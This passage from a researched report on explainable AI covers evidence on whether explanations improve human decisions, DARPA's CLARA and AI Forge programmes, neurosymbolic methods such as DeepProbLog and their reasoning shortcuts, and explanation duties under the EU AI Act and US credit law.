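Recommendations help people a good deal, but explanations add very little. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, Haag's effect of 0.09 standard deviations is less than one point. Even this may be too high, because studies with weaker methods, such as unclear random assignment, reported larger effects. When Haag left out studies at high risk of bias, the effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis also found that explanations made no significant difference, and it suggested that researchers give the subject less attention.

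These are averages over very different tasks, and some explanations probably help. They are also better evidence about post hoc explanations than about readable models, because most of the experiments Haag included used post hoc methods. Rudin's side can therefore argue that people gained little because the explanations were poor, which would fit the failures of LIME, SHAP and saliency maps in other tests. But that argument can't account for the apartment results, because the weights there were completely faithful.

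Another possible reason is that people need to know a subject well before they can judge a recommendation about it. An explanation that mentions a bird's beak, for example, is more useful to someone who knows what the beak should look like. The 2024 analysis describes an experiment in which an AI system was right 73 per cent of the time on two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. When identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

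The results for generative AI are somewhat more favourable to explanations. In the 2026 analysis, people's improvement over working alone was larger in studies where the AI explained itself. But the comparison is with people who had no AI, so the studies with explanations may have used better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of support and found that the best one depended on the task. Explanations written by a language model did best on logical reasoning, perhaps because a reader can check each step of an argument. The paper also cites evidence that fluent but wrong reasons can hide an AI system's errors.

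### "Why this and not that?"

The computer scientist Tim Miller thinks that many explanations fail because they answer the wrong question. In a 2019 review of work in philosophy and psychology, he argued that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. They want the few causes that made the difference rather than a complete list.

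Suppose a medical model gives pneumonia 6 points, 4 for breathlessness and 2 for fever, and gives heart failure 4 points, all for breathlessness. A list of the reasons for pneumonia would put breathlessness first, which wouldn't help a doctor who suspected heart failure, because breathlessness counts equally for both. The doctor would need to know that fever made the difference. Rudin's saliency maps for a husky and a flute have the same fault. They look alike, so they can't show why the network gave one label rather than the other.

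DARPA included "Why not something else?" in its 2017 list of questions that users ask, and Oregon State's reward bars let students compare two attacks in this way. Counterfactual explanations also answer this kind of question. Yet in Haag's analysis, they had an average effect of −0.02, and no type of explanation did significantly better than the others. The range of uncertainty, from −0.26 to 0.21, includes a modest benefit. Counterfactuals may also be more useful to a refused borrower who wants to know what to change than to someone who has to classify a case quickly.

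Miller has since proposed that systems stop recommending one answer and defending it, and instead give the evidence for and against each possibility the user is considering. The third apartment experiment offers some indirect support, because people who had formed their own view first were not misled by the weights. But they still received a single recommendation, so the experiment didn't test his proposal.

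### Who takes part, and in what

Participants in the apartment experiments earned a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, however accurate they were, so they had little reason to study a model closely. They also used it for only one session. A loan officer who works with the same score for a year might learn its faults, or might stop checking it. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, although the 2024 analysis found no significant difference.

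Artificial tasks make experiments easier to control but may leave out what an expert knows. Researchers at Oregon State built their own game because commercial strategy games offer too many possible moves, and Anderson and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for more complex games. Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 experiments, includes a new tool for judging how precisely each experiment defines and measures psychological outcomes.

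Some researchers hope to replace paid participants with AI models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tried this with an earlier experiment, in which showing people similar past cases was the only kind of explanation that improved their decisions. On one of the two tasks, the AI models were so accurate without help that explanations had little left to improve, so the models were poor substitutes for people in testing whether explanations help.

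Most of these experiments also leave out the people who might gain the most, such as auditors and engineers, whose job is to find faults in a model rather than to decide one case. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) came closer to this work in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*. They asked people who knew strategy games, but had no background in AI, to look for flaws in the reasoning of a program that plans several moves ahead. Everyone could see the same diagrams of the moves the program had considered. One group also followed a procedure adapted from the US Army's after-action reviews, in which they wrote down what they thought should happen, watched the game, described what had happened and why, and suggested changes.

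That group reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found a larger share of the ten known flaws, and more of their reports were correct, so the procedure helped them find real flaws. The experiment can't show how many flaws people would have found without explanations, because everyone had them.

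## Government programmes and legal requirements since 2021

DARPA returned to explainability in 2026 with two programmes that take nearly opposite approaches. CLARA pays researchers to build new systems whose outputs come with a proof. AI Forge mostly looks for ways to explain existing large commercial models.

### Proofs as explanations

DARPA's CLARA programme combines machine learning with automated reasoning, the branch of AI that derives conclusions from explicit rules and can show the proof. On the programme's web page, *CLARA*, DARPA criticises the usual industry practice of attaching reasoning components to a language model, as when a chatbot sends a logic puzzle to a separate program and repeats its answer. DARPA wants the learned model itself to use the rules, both while it learns and when it produces an output.

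Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, slides for prospective bidders, illustrates proofs with a pilot system for Regulation W, a US rule that limits dealings between a bank and its affiliates. Suppose a bank with $200 million in capital wants to lend $30 million to a company. In simplified form, a proof might run:

1. The loan breaks the limit, because the company is an affiliate and the loan is too large for one.
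2. The company is an affiliate, because the same parent controls both it and the bank.
3. The loan is too large, because the limit for one affiliate is 10 per cent of capital, or $20 million.

A compliance officer can check each line of the proof. If the parent sold the company last month, she can correct that fact and the program will work out the answer again. The proof is faithful, as MYCIN's explanations were, because the program reached its conclusion by applying these rules.

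Benjamin Grosof, who manages CLARA and helped build the pilot, estimates that the pilot was roughly 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual checks of 2015, with about a hundredth of the false alarms. These are rough figures from someone with a stake in the method. Banking regulation also suits the method unusually well because lawyers had already written the rules, whereas nobody has written rules for a task like recognising a pedestrian.

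### Training a network together with rules

CLARA therefore needs neural networks to supply some of the facts. Grosof's example of how to combine them with logic is the programming language DeepProbLog. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) describes using the language to train a network on pairs of handwritten digits, with each pair labelled only with its sum. A programmer writes the rule for addition, and the network has to learn to recognise the digits.

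Suppose the images show a 0 and a 1, so the label is 1. Early in training, the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being 0 and 0.1 of being 1. It gives the second image 0.2 for 0 and 0.6 for 1. Two combinations add up to 1, and the rule adds their probabilities:

P(sum is 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50

The goal of training is to raise this number. Increasing the probability that the first image is a 0 raises the total at a rate of 0.6, while increasing the probability that it is a 1 raises it at a rate of 0.2. The computer passes these rates back through the network and adjusts its weights, so the network mostly learns to read the first image as a 0. The rule therefore lets the network learn about each digit from a label for the sum.

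With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.2 per cent of sums right, against 93.5 per cent for an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly. With 3,000 pairs, the scores were 92.2 and 78.3 per cent. DeepProbLog only has to learn ten digits, while the ordinary network has to learn roughly a hundred combinations of digits. Manhaeve and colleagues then changed the rule to add two-digit numbers, and DeepProbLog's network got 93.4 per cent of those sums right with no further training.

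These results support DARPA's hope that rules can reduce the training data a system needs. But the system's explanation has the same limit as a concept bottleneck's: it can report that it read a 3 and a 5 and added them, but not how it recognised the 3. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for the whole family of systems.

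### When the symbols mean something else

The network may also attach the wrong meaning to a symbol and still get the right answer. In another experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues gave the network three images and no label except that the third showed the sum of the first two. The network soon learned to classify every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. Adding a penalty for always giving the same answer reliably prevented this only at the strongest of the three settings they tried.

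They also trained two networks on pictures of two coins, labelled only by whether the coins showed the same side. A network that classifies heads as tails does just as well, provided the other network makes the same swap. Of 100 runs, 11 reached the intended solution, 33 reached a different but logically equivalent one, and 56 failed. When the researchers labelled the side of one coin in just ten examples, 92 per cent of runs reached the intended solution.

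Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call such errors reasoning shortcuts and give a more worrying example. A car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Since both lead to the same action, the network can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time. The system would then explain the stop with a formally correct proof based on a red light that wasn't there. If someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must stop for people, the ambulance could drive into them.

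This is a serious problem for a programme that promises verification. A proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true doesn't guarantee the safety of people in the road unless the network applies that label correctly. One of Grosof's examples of a built-in guardrail is a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus, which depends on how well the network detects buses. Marconato and colleagues find that shortcuts are hard to detect unless people label some of the concepts directly. The coin experiment suggests that a few labels may sometimes be enough, but it had only two concepts. In its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), DARPA leaves it to the teams to connect symbols to what they stand for.

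### Why structure matters

Reasoning with probabilities can also take far too long. Suppose a military planner has 600 yes-or-no statements about a supply network, ten for each of 60 depots. She needs a number to record how likely each combination of answers is. Two statements have 4 combinations, three have 8, and 600 have 2^600, which is more than 10^180.

Now suppose that what happens at one depot has no bearing on the others. She can then keep a separate table of 2^10 = 1,024 numbers for each depot and multiply probabilities from different tables to combine them. The 60 tables hold 60 × 2^10 = 61,440 numbers, which any laptop can handle. These figures are Grosof's. CLARA's teams are supposed to look for this kind of structure because it keeps the calculations manageable.

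The saving depends on the depots being independent. If each of three depots has a 10 per cent chance of closing, the separate tables give a 0.1 per cent chance that all three close. But if they close only when a storm hits all three, the true figure is 10 per cent. The planner can repair the model by keeping one set of tables for stormy days and another for calm days. That takes about 123,000 numbers, still very few, but she has to know about storms first.

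A prospective bidder asked DARPA about this, pointing out that in real applications the structure is often unknown and may change. DARPA replied that it expects learning the structure to be one of the programme's technical challenges, but does not accept that this must bring back the impossible computing times. That is reasonable as a research bet. Marra and colleagues are also wary of blanket claims that rule-based methods can't scale, since approximations often help, but they stress that exact calculation generally still requires a great deal of computation. In DeepProbLog, preparing the rules for one example took 0.01 seconds for adding digits and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game with four visible cards, though the program can store and reuse the result.

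### What CLARA asks of its teams

| Target | First phase (15 months) | Second phase (9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full, by automatic proof | Full, by automatic proof |
| Error | No worse than the state of the art | No worse than the state of the art |
| Explanation | At most 10 parts per step | At most 10 parts per step |
| Methods combined | One kind of machine learning, one of reasoning | Two kinds of machine learning, one of reasoning |
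| Computing time | Polynomial when the system is used | Polynomial in training too |
| Training data | No target | Less than the state of the art |

Barceló and colleagues compared models by how quickly they could answer certain questions, counting polynomial computing time as fast. These questions were hard for neural networks in the worst case. A team can probably achieve polynomial time only by limiting what its system can express, by approximating, or by leaving some questions unanswered. Grosof recommends, among other techniques, labelling certain conclusions "undefined" instead of working them out.

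The limit of ten parts keeps each step of a proof short, but the whole proof can still be long. If every step unfolds into ten parts, there are 1,000 parts three levels down. The target also measures the proof's form, not whether anyone understands it. When one bidder asked whether teams should plan for the ethical review that experiments on people require, DARPA said it didn't expect the development teams to need it. The 2017 programme, by contrast, tested explanations on thousands of people. The change is risky because even faithful explanations have helped users little in experiments.

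The accuracy target is demanding in principle, because systems may not make more errors in exchange for being explainable. In practice, the difficulty depends largely on the task, and each team proposes its own application and the benchmark to beat. Independent evaluators will, however, check the results and set additional problems at two hackathons. A team that matches the best existing system at checking shipping schedules will have shown that a system can provide proofs without losing accuracy on that task, but not that it can do so with photographs or conversation.

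Language models are in scope because they are neural networks. But each award is limited to a total of $2 million over two years, and teams have to pay for their own computing. This is enough to test an idea on small models or adapt an open one, but far too little to train a model with a new design that could rival the leading systems.

DARPA planned to choose the CLARA teams by 16 June 2026 and begin on 22 June. A team that started on time would be less than halfway through the first phase in December. DARPA's published documents on the programme contain plans and targets but no results. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, the agency believes the existing examples give only "preliminary hope".

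### Can rules cover what large networks do?

The most serious doubt about CLARA is that large networks are useful mainly for tasks that nobody could reduce to rules. DARPA partly addresses this by allowing teams to learn the rules from data instead of writing them. That would widen the range of tasks, but a learned rule comes without the reasons an expert could give for it, and it may depend on concepts that have no name.

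The approach looks most promising where people already have good rules and need a network only to supply a few facts. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* describes one such project, announced in November 2026 and funded by the US Department of Energy. It connects a network trained on factory data to a map of engineering rules, so the system can flag a problem and show its reasoning. A plant engineer could probably check both the facts and the rules, while a passenger in a self-driving car doesn't have time to.

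DARPA may also be too dismissive of add-on safeguards. Marra and colleagues point to AlphaProof and other systems in which a neural network proposes a mathematical proof and a separate program checks it. If the checker accepts the proof, it can be trusted however opaque the network is, because the proof contains everything needed to verify it. The check doesn't explain how the network found the proof. In a car, by contrast, an outside safety layer can block any action that breaks a rule, but it has to rely on some system's perception of the road, and so does a rule inside the model.

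Building requirements into a network's design has one clear advantage over checking the network after training. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that methods for verifying trained networks often depend on simplified assumptions or very heavy computation. A developer who designs a network so that it can't produce a forbidden output avoids that verification. The guarantee covers only that output, and the rest of the network stays as hard to interpret as before.

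### AI Forge and models that already exist

AI Forge grew out of the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a DARPA-led programme on the interpretability of AI systems, their control and their resistance to attack. DARPA runs it jointly with the National Science Foundation (NSF), in collaboration with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A workshop in January 2026 brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. In June the programme published a report, *AI Forge*, which lists 15 research challenges, five of them under interpretability.

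Four of the five concern explaining systems. The first is to find out which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision, well enough for an operator to predict how the model will behave under stress. The second is to trace a failure that develops over many steps, without any access to the model's internals. The third is to automate explanation, and here the report warns that automation may produce fluent but unfaithful accounts that people trust too much. The fourth is to explain why an AI agent took a whole sequence of actions, including its plans, its use of tools and its changes to its own memory. (The fifth is about judging AI systems that do scientific research, which is mostly a different problem.)

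Nearly all of this is post hoc. The report's questions assume a powerful system that somebody else built and an operator has to understand, though the report doesn't exclude redesigning models. This focus probably reflects who took part. The companies own the strongest models, and the government wants to use them soon. A university team can study such a model for a year, but it can't retrain it from scratch with readable parts.

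The report sets a better standard than DARPA had in 2017. The standard is causal claims that people can test and explanations that predict failures. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues examined failed roughly this kind of test on ordinary faults, so current methods don't reliably meet the programme's standard.

Universities were keen to take part. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information and says they confirm an urgent nationwide demand. The responses show interest in funding and in access to the companies' models and computers, not that the problems can be solved. According to the request, DARPA expects to fund several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more.

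NSF announced that the programme plans to revise its challenges every six months, and it has already changed them substantially. The second list, on the forum website run by GovSignals, reduces interpretability to two challenges: predicting emerging failures and establishing what caused them. It moves the evaluation of AI scientists to a new heading, assurance. The narrower list is probably an improvement, because researchers can tell whether a warning came before a failure and whether removing the supposed cause prevents the failure. But it also moves further from the idea of a model that people can read, since an operator might get a reliable warning from a tool that is itself opaque.

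### China, Europe and South Korea

Other governments have funded both approaches. The National Natural Science Foundation of China runs a major research plan on explainable and generalisable AI methods, which supports work on deep learning theory and new methods. CHIST-ERA, a network of mostly European research funders, included explainable machine learning in its 2019 call, which funded projects such as ANTIDOTE, which used arguments to explain medical diagnoses. South Korea's science ministry has supported an explainable AI centre led by Jaesik Choi, now at the university KAIST, and a later project on plug-and-play explanations and ways to verify them.

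These programmes fund many separate projects with different aims, so they provide no common test for comparing built-in and post hoc explanations. DARPA's first programme did not provide one either.

### Explanation as a legal duty

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires explainability in high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or sort job applications, but leaves developers to work out how to achieve it. Developers must design such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may fail.

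The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, so no one had yet settled in detail how a developer could demonstrate that a system was sufficiently transparent, as the Act required.

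Although Article 13 is a rule about design, it doesn't require an interpretable model in Rudin's sense. A developer could try to comply by combining an opaque network with good documentation and a post hoc explanation tool. Whether that is enough will depend on the standards and on how regulators read the word "interpret". A bank employee who knows that a score of 80 means a 5 per cent risk of default can interpret the output in one sense, even if she doesn't know why a particular applicant got 80.

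Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled people refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, prohibits lenders from saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

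The commentary also suggests ways to pick the reasons from a points score. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified. The applicant from the first section got 2 points for income, 2 for her job, 0 for housing and −3 for a missed payment. If people who just qualified averaged 1.6, 1.4, 0.5 and −0.3, she is 0.5 points behind them on housing and 2.7 behind on missed payments, so the lender should list the missed payment first.

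With a neural network, the lender has no such list of points to compare. It needs an attribution method to produce one, and the popular methods can be misleading about which change would help an applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, which still apply, so a lender that can't find the true reasons for its model's refusals has a legal problem.

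The US duty applies to the lender after a refusal and benefits the applicant, while Article 13 applies to the developer beforehand and benefits the organisation that uses the system. The US rule doesn't regulate design, but it may constrain design more than Article 13 does, because a refused applicant can check the stated reason against her own records and complain if it is false. She can't tell, however, when a reason is true of her but played no part in the decision, as in the overdraft example.

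Lenders have met the US duty for decades with scorecards, which is good evidence that people can build useful credit models whose decisions can be explained. This doesn't show that a language model could meet the same duty, because the reasons for its output may not correspond to columns in a table. Article 13 is even weaker evidence of feasibility, since a legislature can require something that engineers don't yet know how to do. But such a law can give a company a reason to pay for the research or choose a simpler model, because the company has to explain its system before selling it.
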